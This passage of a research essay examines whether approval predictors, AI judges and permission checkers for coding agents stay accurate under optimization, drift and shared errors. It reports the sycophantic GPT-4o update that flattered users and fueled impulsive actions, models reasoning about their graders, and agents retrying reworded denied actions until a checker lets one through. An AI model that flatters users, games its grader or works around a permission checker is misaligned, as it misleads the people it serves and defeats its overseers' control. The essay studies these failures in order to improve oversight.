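where M is the number of comparisons the grader learned from and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, up to a constant, further optimization brings no improvement. More comparisons raise this ceiling, but very slowly. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 raises it by about 3 percent, and doubling it would take 100,000 to the fourth power, which nobody will ever collect.

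This formula levels off instead of turning down like the 2022 curve. In either case, the grader's score is a poor guide to when to stop training, because it can keep rising after quality has stopped improving. The slow growth also qualifies Drexler's claim that pooled experience will improve a model of approval. Pooled experience helps, but a developer who trains hard against the model quickly uses up the improvement.

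Developers can use a rubric to specify what to reward, but the model in training adapts to the judge's reading of the rubric, so obvious shortcuts may remain. *TASTE* gave human researchers and AI judges the same rubric, which included an instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. The AI judges did so anyway. Their explanations suggested that this consideration had driven 42 percent of their predictions when two proposals answered the same question, compared with 5 percent when the questions differed. Removing the question from the judges' input improved their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs concerned.

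A model trained to please such a judge would presumably learn to restate the question and answer it point by point, whether or not the research was worth doing. A consistent bias like this is worse for training than random errors, which partly cancel out over many examples. The order in which *TASTE*'s judges read two proposals also changed their probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. A developer can easily fix that bias by running the judge in both orders and averaging the results, but this kind of correction only works for biases that somebody has found.

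Recent models can also reason about the grader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. In the 2022 experiments, optimization found the grader's mistakes by trial and error. A model that reasons about how the grader scores might find them in fewer trials, and none of the curves above was fitted to a model doing that.

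### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, is the best-known case of a deployed model that pleased its raters too well. OpenAI trains such models with several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

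The updated model was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them toward impulsive actions and reinforced their negative emotions. Besides the thumbs data, the update included changes involving memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

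Changing the weights on the reward signals can push a model toward flattery even if every score stays the same. Suppose a candid reply gets 1.0 from the primary signal and 0.2 from the user feedback signal, while a flattering reply gets 0.4 and 0.9. If feedback has a weight of 10 percent, the candid reply wins by 0.92 to 0.45. If feedback has a weight of 50 percent, the flattering reply wins by 0.65 to 0.60, and training favors it. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI has not published the real weights.

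OpenAI's tests before the launch did not stop the update. The model did well on standard evaluations of its behavior, but none of the evaluations used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. In a trial, a small number of users also seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the evaluation and trial results instead, and later called this "the wrong call".

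The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when the metrics look good.

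This failure differs from the one Gao and colleagues measured, in which small reward models became worse at predicting the gold model's scores. The thumbs signal may have been quite accurate about users' immediate reactions, since people did like the answers when they read them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a first account from earlier the same week, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A person who asks whether to quit a job might press thumbs-up on an enthusiastic yes and regret it a month later. A predictor trained on the user's first judgment will miss the later one, however much data it has.

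The user trial could not expose the difference because, like the training, it relied on what users liked at the time. A useful check on a target needs a different kind of evidence, such as the expert testers' doubts. However, OpenAI changed several things at once and gives no figures for how much the thumbs data contributed, so the case can't show that this data alone would have caused the trouble.

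The episode also shows a limit of the argument for predicted approval in the essay on approval-directed agents. The essay argues that people would reject a plan to brainwash them if they could judge it in advance. ChatGPT's users saw no plan in advance and rated finished replies after the flattery had affected them. A predictor might well have predicted disapproval of a plan to "agree with the user's angry account of a quarrel in order to please them", but only if someone had written that description for it.

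### Grading work that people find hard to judge

People can recognize flattery when they step back from it, but some work is harder to assess. In his fifth claim, Drexler expected the criteria for approving such work to become intractable. A research proposal is one example, because its value depends on how a technique will turn out, how future AI systems will behave and what else the money could have paid for.

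*TASTE* directly tests whether models can predict approval in such a case. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion, scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident in both scores. The model's task is to identify which proposal that researcher preferred.

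The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher 60 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree 77 percent of the time. Random guessing would agree 50 percent of the time, so the model's margin over chance was roughly a third of the margin estimated for experienced researchers.

Even that may be an overstatement. The 19 models tested ranged in accuracy from about 41 to 60 percent. If 19 models had guessed on 92 pairs, the best would probably have scored close to 60 percent and the worst close to 40. Picking the top model is itself a best-of-19 selection, so it tends to favor luck in the same way. Fable's result has some other support. With more time to reason, its accuracy rose from 48 to 60 percent, and it rose by the same amount when the model scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats.

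Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this task, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

The comparison with people has drawn two objections in the online discussion of *TASTE*. One reader pointed out that the researchers had discussed their verdicts and the models had not. A benchmark author replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that a researcher had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither people nor models had enough time to form a considered opinion. That seems right, so the 77 percent describes quick judgments. Research managers who spend a day on a proposal might agree with each other more, or find better reasons to disagree.

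The researchers' low initial agreement is at least as important as the models' scores. Before discussion, two researchers who had not worked together agreed on 53 percent of preferences, hardly better than chance. Discussion raised agreement clearly above chance only for verdicts that a researcher held with strong confidence, where it reached 68 percent. Misreading caused 17 percent of disagreements, but 23 percent came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21 percent from giving different weight to importance, novelty and tractability. Outside the 92 selected pairs, researchers often have no shared verdict for a predictor to learn.

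Giving the models examples of the researchers' past verdicts helped some models but not others. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. A model can predict a reviewer's habits this way without learning anything about which research is good.

This supports Drexler's claim that approval is hard to model for tasks with broad effects, although one small benchmark in one field can't settle it. Models can still be good at research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments for eight open-ended problems in AI research while a separate coding agent carried them out. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each experiment returned a score that didn't depend on anyone's opinion, and a developer can train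 on such a score without predicting approval. Proposals about the risks of future systems have no such score, and a model trained to satisfy today's judges of them would learn mostly from the judges' biases.

### Retries within a session

A gate can also become an optimization target while an agent is running, without any training. Drexler's planner could revise a blocked plan and resubmit it, and coding agents routinely do this after a denial. The revision is often safer. But if it does the same thing as the original and only looks better to the checker, the agent has optimized against the checker's errors.

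Claude Code hands the decision back to the user after three denials in a row, and Codex ends the agent's turn. Suppose each new version of a bad action has an independent 17 percent chance of getting through, the miss rate Anthropic reported for overeager actions. At least one version would then get through 43 percent of the time within three attempts, and 98 percent of the time within 20. The limit therefore removes much of the risk but leaves it well above the 17 percent for a single attempt.

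A checker that has understood an action correctly will probably also block a reworded version, which makes retries less useful than the calculation assumes. But the agent receives a reason with each denial, so it doesn't have to guess blindly. Choosing the best of three attempts is very weak optimization as measured by KL divergence, with a d of about 0.66. However, Gao and colleagues warn that a small, well-targeted change can alter behavior substantially without adding much divergence.

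A retry's chance of success also depends on what information the checker receives. A better explanation can win approval from Codex's reviewer on a second attempt, but not from auto mode's classifier, which doesn't receive explanations. When Claude Code reaches a limit on denials, the decision goes to the user, who may approve the action as readily as Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands. This prompt is at least rare, because it appears only after three denials, and it would be more useful if it showed the user what the checker had objected to.

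Retry limits don't stop an agent from learning to get past a permission checker over many sessions. If a developer trains a coding agent with the checker switched on and rewards the agent for finishing tasks, versions that get past the checker will finish more tasks and earn more reward. Training then optimizes the agent against the checker, even though the checker only approves or blocks actions. A developer could detect this by having people review a sample of approved actions from before and after training, to see whether the share that should have been blocked has gone up.

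## Do the predictors stay accurate as inputs, rules and models change?

A predictor can also become less accurate when nobody is optimizing against it. Let x be an item, such as a post or a proposed action, let y be the principal's verdict on it, and let f(x) be the predictor's verdict. The predictor's error rate is

error rate = Σ P(x) × P(y ≠ f(x) | x), summed over the items x

Three things in this formula can change after a company puts a predictor into use:

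- **Input drift** is a change in P(x), the mix of items. For example, forum users start insulting each other with slang that the classifier never met in training.
- **Rule drift** is a change in P(y | x), the principal's verdict on the same item. A forum that used to ban political posts might start allowing them.
- **Model drift** is a change in f. A company replaces the classifier, or replaces the chat model whose activations a probe uses.

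Input drift can make a predictor less accurate even if its output for every item stays the same. Suppose a classifier misses 1 percent of plain insults and 40 percent of coded ones. If coded insults grow from 5 to 30 percent of all insults, the overall miss rate rises from about 3 to about 13 percent.

### New text, new languages and new kinds of work

OpenAI's moderation classifier covered eight categories in 2022 and covers 13 today. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that models trained on public datasets did badly on OpenAI's live traffic. The public examples were usually short texts from sites like Twitter and Wikipedia, while real requests were much longer. A model trained on public data scored 0.06 out of 1 at detecting self-harm content in live traffic. Adding synthetic examples and 60,000 labeled samples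 of live traffic raised the score to 0.62.

Harmful samples were hard to find because they were rare. Only 0.04 percent of sampled prompts involved self-harm, for example. The team used active learning, in which the current model helps choose what people label. It selected some items at random, some that the model scored as likely violations, and some with uncertain scores. In a test, about 40 percent of the items chosen this way were violations, compared with 3.4 percent of random items. But if the model scores a new kind of threat as clearly harmless, only the random selection can pick it up. For a category as rare as threatening hate speech, 2,000 random items would contain less than one example on average.

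Accuracy on newer text is hard to measure because the mix of posts can change too. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60 over that period, but most of the apparent decline came from the mix of posts, because F1 also falls when hateful posts become a smaller share of the sample. That share can be calculated from the scores of one small model that labeled nothing hateful. Such a model's F1 on harmless posts is 2q / (1 + q), where q is the share of posts that are harmless, so its scores imply that about half of the 2017 posts were hateful but only about 29 percent of the 2022 posts were. With those shares, GPT-4o's results imply that it caught about 81 percent of hateful posts in both years, while the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged rose from about 31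 to 36 percent.

In another test, which better isolates the effect of new vocabulary, the researchers replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined one that kept the meaning, so the correct verdict should have stayed the same. GPT-4o changed its verdict in 9 percent of cases and Perspective API in 3 percent. Older classifiers may be more fragile. According to *HALTT* (2026), earlier research consistently found sharp drops in performance when hate speech classifiers were used on text written long before or after their training data.

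Accuracy can fall much further when the language changes. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested guards in English and ten African languages. The smaller version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 0.97 in English and 0.78 when both the policy and the conversation were in an African language. The larger version fell from 0.95 to 0.52, but scored 0.81 when only the conversation was in an African language, so much of its drop came from translating the policy. The African versions came from Google Translate, and although the researchers filtered out poor translations, the remaining errors may explain some of the loss. Training data in the right languages seems to help a great deal. *IndicGuard* (2026) presents a guard built for Indian languages that scores only about 0.01 lower in ten of them than in English.

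Developers are also applying guards built for chat to records of agents' actions. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) points out that the danger in these records can come from several steps together. In the tests for *AgentDoG* (2026), researchers gave most chat guards one exchange between user and agent at a time and counted the whole run as unsafe if a guard flagged any exchange. Under this rule, a guard that wrongly flags 1 percent of exchanges, each independently, will flag about 40 percent of harmless 50-exchange runs. It may still miss an agent that copies customer records into a folder and later makes the folder public, since either step could be harmless alone.

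### Meta's change of rules and thresholds

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would allow more speech on its platforms and make fewer moderation mistakes. Its systems would keep searching for illegal and high-severity content, but Meta would rely more on user reports for less severe violations. It also turned off some automated systems that made too many mistakes and raised the thresholds of others. The digital rights group SMEX says the update also included new definitions.

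If a classifier scored a post 0.8 for hateful conduct, Meta would remove it under a threshold of 0.7 in December but leave it up under a threshold of 0.9 in February. The post might also stay up because nobody reports it, or because a new definition permits it. The classifier itself is the same on both dates, and only the new definition changes which verdict is correct, as Anthropic's rewritten biology constitution did for many student questions. A classifier trained on December's labels will keep predicting verdicts under December's policy until Meta retrains it.

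Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. By the end of March, Meta had halved its mistakes in the United States, but it was also removing much less. eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports 3.4 million removals for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. If a platform goes from 150 mistakes in 1,000 removals to 75 in 460, it halves its mistakes, but the share of its removals that are wrong rises from 15 to 16 percent. These figures don't show whether this happened at Meta, because the removals are worldwide and the halving is only for the United States.

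Fewer mistakes probably explain less than half of the drop in removals. If at most 20 percent of removals were wrong, eliminating every mistake would have reduced removals by at most 20 percent, but removals for hateful conduct fell by 54 percent. Unless people posted far less hateful conduct, or mistakes were much more common in this category, most of the posts that were no longer removed would have broken the earlier rules.

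Meta reported that the prevalence of violating content was largely unchanged, except that on Facebook bullying rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to about 0.09 percent. The increase in violent and graphic content is small in absolute terms but roughly 30 to 50 percent in relative terms, and Meta attributes part of it to its efforts to reduce mistakes. Prevalence includes only content that breaks the rules, so a post that a new definition permits would no longer count.

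### When the scoring model changes

Google released Perspective API in 2017, and by 2021 it was processing about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop. Researchers used it to measure how toxic language models' output was, often comparing new scores with ones published years earlier. But Google retrained the model from time to time and didn't announce every update.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored a widely used set of about 100,000 prompts with a toxicity-scoring service that had first rated them in 2020. The service rated 21,744 of the prompts toxic in 2020 and 11,676 in February 2023. The paper also rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark less than six months old. The toxicity results changed for 13 models, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to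 23rd even though its output was the same. The experiment can't show which scores were better, since people didn't label the texts again.

They advised rescoring old text before comparing it with new text, which will be impossible once Perspective API closes at the end of 2026. According to the closure notice, it is closing because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Google accepted requests for access or larger quotas only until February 2026 and isn't directly helping users move to another service.

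AI judges can change even more abruptly. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had successive models review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share that received an accepting score was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, than with Opus 4.6, released that February. Between two versions of Gemini, the share fell by 53 points on 60 papers. On a smaller sample, Opus 4.6 was much more lenient than human reviewers and Opus 5.5 was harsher than them. Opus 4.6 gave accepting scores to 82 percent of papers and Opus 5.5 to 12 percent, while human reviewers gave them 31 percent of the time.

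The two Opus versions still ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on 57 papers. The upgrade would therefore affect someone who picks the top 30 percent less than someone who accepts every paper above a fixed score. Telling both models that about 30 percent of papers are accepted didn't close the gap, which grew from 68 to 79 points on the smaller sample. Much of the difference came from the written critiques. Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6, and a third model found textual support for over 80 percent of the weaknesses from each. The newer model may find more real faults without allowing for how many an acceptable paper usually has.

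Newer judges aren't always harsher, though. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared adjacent versions of three open models on research proposals and distinguished three kinds of change:

| What changes | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| All scores move up or down | A new version of Qwen was more lenient, by about a third of a standard deviation | Adjust the scores or threshold |
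| Items change places in the ranking | Proposal A used to beat proposal B and now loses | Score the old items again |
| Scores no longer separate the items | A new version of Mistral Small gave 93 percent of proposals the same score | Don't use the new version for this task |

Real upgrades can combine these effects. The new Qwen mostly shifted its scores, but 37 percent of its top-ranked proposals also changed. The new Mistral's scores became almost useless for judging proposals, though it could still separate items when judging code. It still wrote critiques specific to each proposal, so a developer who read only the critiques wouldn't have noticed the problem. Zhang and Yang propose testing each new judge with about 200 calls on the intended task before relying on it.

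A developer can avoid upgrades by pinning a version, so that the software always requests the same one, but the provider may withdraw that version. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, lost access to one of 12 judges partway through a study of essay grading. All five version changes in the study altered how severely the judge graded, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Pinning also doesn't make verdicts perfectly repeatable. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two pinned versions of Claude Sonnet changed roughly 4 to 5 percent of their verdicts when the researchers repeated the test.

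An upgrade can stop a checker from returning verdicts, as when Claude Opus 5.5 refused every request for a second-stage verdict in Claude Code. A probe may also fail when the model it monitors changes. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) examines classifiers that use a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text. Developers typically assume that embeddings stay stable when they update the model. The paper simulates updates by altering the embeddings, so its tests measure how sensitive the classifiers are to such changes but not how much a typical update would change the embeddings.

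### Noticing that accuracy has fallen

A classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95 to 80 percent produces no error message, as Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out. Someone has to supply correct verdicts for comparison, and these rarely arrive in real time. Each of the usual checks leaves something out:

| Check | Can detect | Can overlook |
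|---|---|---|
| Score a fixed, human-labeled set again | A changed predictor | New inputs and new rules |
| Compare recent scores with earlier ones | Changed inputs or a changed predictor | New rules, and whether accuracy fell |
| Have people label a recent random sample | All three kinds of drift | Rare misses |
| Count overrides and successful appeals | False refusals that users contest | Misses |

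A fixed set is good at catching model drift because its items and labels never change. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, mixed such items into the stream of work an AI judge was scoring and detected a real version change in all 60 runs. A common alternative is to repeat an ordinary significance test after every new score. This gave a false alarm on 75 percent of streams where nothing had changed, because each test could raise one by chance. The fixed set can be small if the change is large. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes, but the smallest change took about 100.

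Comparing a classifier's scores over time needs no labels, but an unusual week of news can change the scores without making the classifier less accurate. Leong found that false alarms became 5.4 times as common when an alarm set using more uniform traffic was applied to varied traffic.

Labeling recent items under the current rules is the most direct check, but it works much better for false refusals than for misses. Suppose a classifier screens a million items, of which 400 are harmful. It catches 320, misses 80 and blocks 1,000 harmless ones. Reviewers could read all 1,320 blocked items in a few days and find every false refusal. The 80 misses are among almost 999,000 allowed items, and a random sample of 10,000 would contain fewer than one of them on average. If the number of misses doubled, the sample would probably not reveal it.

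Users don't make up for this. Someone whose post disappears usually knows about it and has a reason to complain, but a miss gets recorded only if somebody notices the harm, connects it to the system and reports it. An attacker who gets a forbidden answer will keep quiet, and a colleague whose files an agent deleted may never learn why they are gone. Since its change, Meta has relied more on user reports to find less severe violations, and SMEX notes that these reports depend on individual judgment and that people use the reporting tools inconsistently. Appeals and restored posts both fell after the change, but either fewer mistakes or fewer removals could explain that, and neither number measures how much harmful content stayed up.

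### What pooled experience contains

Drexler hoped that successes, failures and complaints from many copies of a service would keep improving the model of approval. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard at the Chinese company Sangfor Technologies that improves in roughly this way. The system takes about 30 examples of a newly discovered failure, generates thousands of related training examples and retrains the guard. When requests for help with gambling became a problem, the existing guard caught 43 percent of them. After retraining, it caught 99 percent and wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of harmless requests. On another new kind of request, retraining cut the share of harmless ones it blocked from 67 percent to under 2 percent.

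An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, while the earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Over two months the system fixed 14 of 15 problems, and the guard kept its accuracy on earlier ones. This is good evidence that a predictor can learn quickly once someone has identified a failure. The 16 to 24 hours don't include the time before anyone noticed the failure. Ming and colleagues report that new categories of harm are discovered mainly through customers, such as a bank that finds gambling requests in its own traffic.

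Training a predictor on complaints can also shift it in the wrong direction. If a guard makes 500 false refusals and 500 misses, and people report 10 percent of the false refusals but only 1 percent of the misses, the developer receives 50 examples of blocking too much and 5 of blocking too little. Training on these reports unweighted would mostly teach the guard to allow more, even though the two errors were equally common. Giving each reported miss ten times the weight would correct this, but the developer would have to know the reporting rates, and the rate for misses is very hard to estimate. Bounties that pay only for misses create the opposite bias, but the two biases may not cancel.

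Sangfor partly avoids this dependence by searching for traffic unlike the guard's training data. When at least 30 such conversations form a cluster, staff examine them, even if no one has complained. This can find a new category of harm that many users ask about, but not misses that are rare or closely resemble familiar traffic.

Old training examples can also become misleading. Each time Sangfor retrains its guard, it uses all the examples it has kept, which prevents the guard from forgetting earlier threats. If a company with a similar archive changed its definitions, as Meta did, its guard would keep being trained on the old policy until someone found and relabeled the affected examples.

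## Is the predictor separate from what it judges?

If a predictor and the system it checks are separate components, a developer can retrain or replace an outdated predictor without changing the system. Drexler's first claim was that the two can be separate and that the predictor need not be an agent. But a predictor that runs as its own program can still make the same mistakes as the agent it checks, depend on that agent for its facts, or become an agent itself.

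### Separate errors

A checker is most useful when it catches what the agent gets wrong. Consider situations where the obvious next step is one that the user would object to. Let m₁ be the share in which the agent proposes that step anyway, and m₂ the share in which the checker would approve it. Both go wrong in a share equal to

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both rates are 10 percent and the errors are independent, both go wrong in 1 percent of situations. At a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 5.5 percent. The checker then approves 55 percent of the bad steps that the agent actually proposes, although it would miss only 10 percent in a test on all the situations. A miss rate from a general test can therefore greatly understate how many of a particular agent's mistakes get through.

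Drexler expects AI systems to check one another, and wants the critics to differ in their knowledge, histories and roles. Using models from different companies may not be enough, because their errors are often similar. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93 percent of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. For estimating an error rate, n judges with an average error correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, so these three were equivalent to about 1.4. On a second dataset, the three averaged 71 percent accuracy individually, but their majority vote was right only 68 percent of the time.

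Across the leading models in the study, the correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between three versions of Gemini. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that models from the same company make more similar mistakes, but so do accurate models from different companies. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

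A weaker model makes more mistakes, but they are less like a strong model's. In the data from Hossain and colleagues, the correlation between a leading model's errors and a small open model's was only 0.07. Leading models were wrong on about 11 percent of pairs on average, and small ones on about 34 percent. From these figures, the formula implies that two leading models from different companies would both be wrong on about 5.3 percent of pairs, and a leading model and a small one on about 4.8 percent. The small model would catch slightly more of the leading model's errors, despite being wrong three times as often. But it would also contradict the leading model on 33 percent of the pairs the leading model got right, compared with 6 percent for a second leading model. In a permission checker, many of those contradictions would be false refusals.

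A checker with a different design may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models, which only return probabilities, with language models that reason before they answer, using nine collections of texts that people had already judged. On the most confident errors of one decision model, Jev, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent if the errors had been independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 48 percent. Sending uncertain cases from a decision model to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with ideal thresholds.

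Some of these shared errors may be errors in the reference labels. Suppose 4 percent of the labels are wrong, and two judges each independently misjudge 4 percent of cases. Each judge would appear to be wrong about 8 percent of the time, and their errors would have a correlation of about 0.46, even though their actual mistakes were unrelated. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each pair, which hardly changed the correlation on their main dataset, but the adjustment may not remove the effect of wrong labels. The measured correlations between very accurate judges are therefore probably too high.

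### When a model judges its own work

Bad labels are much less of a problem when software can check the answer. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on requirements that software can check, such as avoiding commas or passing a programming test. When an output failed a requirement, some judges were over 50 percent more likely to mark it as passed if they had written it themselves. On the programming tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own code as in code from unrelated models, probably because it had already avoided the faults it could recognize and the ones left were those it was bad at spotting. A majority vote among models from five families reduced the bias on the instruction-following tests but did not eliminate it.

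Kim and colleagues describe how a judge can overrate related models without any favoritism. A judge that would have given a particular wrong answer itself will mark that answer as correct, so it will overstate the accuracy of any model that shares its mistakes. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model had scored 51 percent on a multiple-choice version of the test and the small Qwen model only 41 percent.

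AI judges can favor their own answers even when the writer of each answer is hidden. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors, then rank all eight answers to each question without labels showing which model wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked those answers, by an average of 1.22 places. Adding the labels slightly reduced the difference. The models may simply have different standards for a good answer and apply them both when writing and when judging.

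Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested how much of the apparent self-preference is real. They measured how strongly a judge preferred its own wrong answer to a better one, then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judge's preference for the replacement accounted for an average of 89.6 percent of the apparent self-preference, and half of the experiments lost statistical significance. Most of the effect seems to come from uncertainty on hard questions rather than from anything specific to the judge's own work. A checker would still be least reliable on questions its own model tends to get wrong.

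Separating the checker's context from the agent's helps, even when both use the same model. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn in a conversation than when a user presented it in a new one. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction. For ordinary code, models rated a working patch above a faulty one 99 percent of the time in a new conversation, compared with 89 percent when they rated a patch in the same response that produced it. Merely telling a model that it had written the action had little effect. The bias was much weaker for actions that other models had produced, so a developer who tests a self-checking agent on stored examples could miss most of it.

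The main permission checkers already run in a separate call, but they usually come from the same company as the agent. These were the combinations in *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents*:

| Product | Agent | Checker | Receives tool output | Can look up facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | No | No |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes, shortened | Yes, without changing anything |
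| Qwen Code | Qwen 3.7 Max | Qwen 3.7 Max | No | No |

Anthropic's weapons probes are even less separate, since they run inside the guarded model. None of the studies of correlated errors measures how often a coding agent oversteps and its checker approves, so the harm from these pairings is unknown. Choosing a checker from another company might not reduce it much. When Yang and colleagues gave the same 227 actions to nine models, including ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, the miss rates ranged from 29 to 87 percent. The setting that best distinguished out-of-scope actions from authorized ones missed 29 percent of the former and blocked 30 percent of the latter. Nearly all the out-of-scope actions broke rules that the user had not stated, so the agent and the checker were working from the same incomplete request.

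### Separate information

A checker is more likely to notice an agent's mistakes if it sees different information than the agent does. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and tool output from auto mode's classifier so that they can't influence its verdict, but the classifier may need facts from that output to apply the user's rules.

Yang and colleagues used a common procedure with several models and found that checkers without tool output missed 55 percent of out-of-scope job cancellations under the original requests. When the requests stated which jobs the agent could cancel, the checkers still missed 60 percent, because a job number alone doesn't show whose job it is. When the checkers also received the tool output, they missed only 4 percent.

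An agent's explanation is an argument for approval, whereas a list of jobs and their owners is evidence that a checker can use to reach its own verdict. But evidence supplied by the agent can still contain its mistakes. If the agent reads an outdated list that says job 4812 belongs to the user, a checker that receives the same list will repeat the error. The checker could instead get the current owner directly from the scheduling system, or ordinary software could look it up and pass it to the checker, much as Claude Code already does with unsaved changes. This would give the checker the facts it needs while keeping the agent's arguments from influencing its verdict.

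Codex's reviewer can make such queries itself, though OpenAI says it rarely does. The extra material it receives can also mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. They don't say how often this worked or which information was responsible, so it is unclear how much of the risk comes from the reviewer's wider access.

### A narrow job for a capable model

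OpenAI describes its reviewer as "itself a Codex agent with a narrower job than the main agent". This is consistent with Drexler's first claim, which is only that a predictor can be something other than an agent. Linear probes and decision models show that this is possible. It is less clear whether the most useful predictors will be non-agents, or whether a reviewer that reasons and runs queries can still have a bounded role.

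Drexler argues that broad knowledge is compatible with a narrow task. In his translation example, learning more about the world improves the translations without giving the system anything else to do. Nobody needs to define translation formally, because the training data, the measure of success and the limits on resources determine the task. Safety depends on how a system uses its knowledge. Drexler warns that a similar understanding of people could create enormous risks if autonomous corporations used it to maximize profit without constraint. He leaves open how many tasks are as easy to bound as translation.

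Permission checking seems to be one of them. Judging whether a user would want a database deleted may require a lot of knowledge about software, companies and people, but the reviewer still has only to approve or deny the action. Trębacz and colleagues add that a separate reviewer makes the approval policy easier to evaluate, monitor and improve. They also say that Auto-review is not meant to protect against a model that strategically hides its intent.

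In his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that systems limited to giving information, which he calls tools, will lose out to agents. His first argument is economic. If a person's decisions take half the time in a process, making everything else instantaneous only doubles its speed. As AI improves, companies therefore gain more by removing the person, even if the AI is worse in some respects.

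Branwen's second argument is that agents will also be better at the intellectual work. An agent can choose which data to examine, how long to think about a hard case and what experiment to run next, while a tool must work with what it receives. An agent can also decline to act when acting wouldn't help, so in principle it can do at least as well as any tool. Branwen notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

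The spread of permission checkers supports the economic argument. Waiting for people was slowing coding agents down, and Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. The companies gave the approval decision to a separate component with a narrow task, as Drexler proposed, rather than letting the agent approve its own actions.

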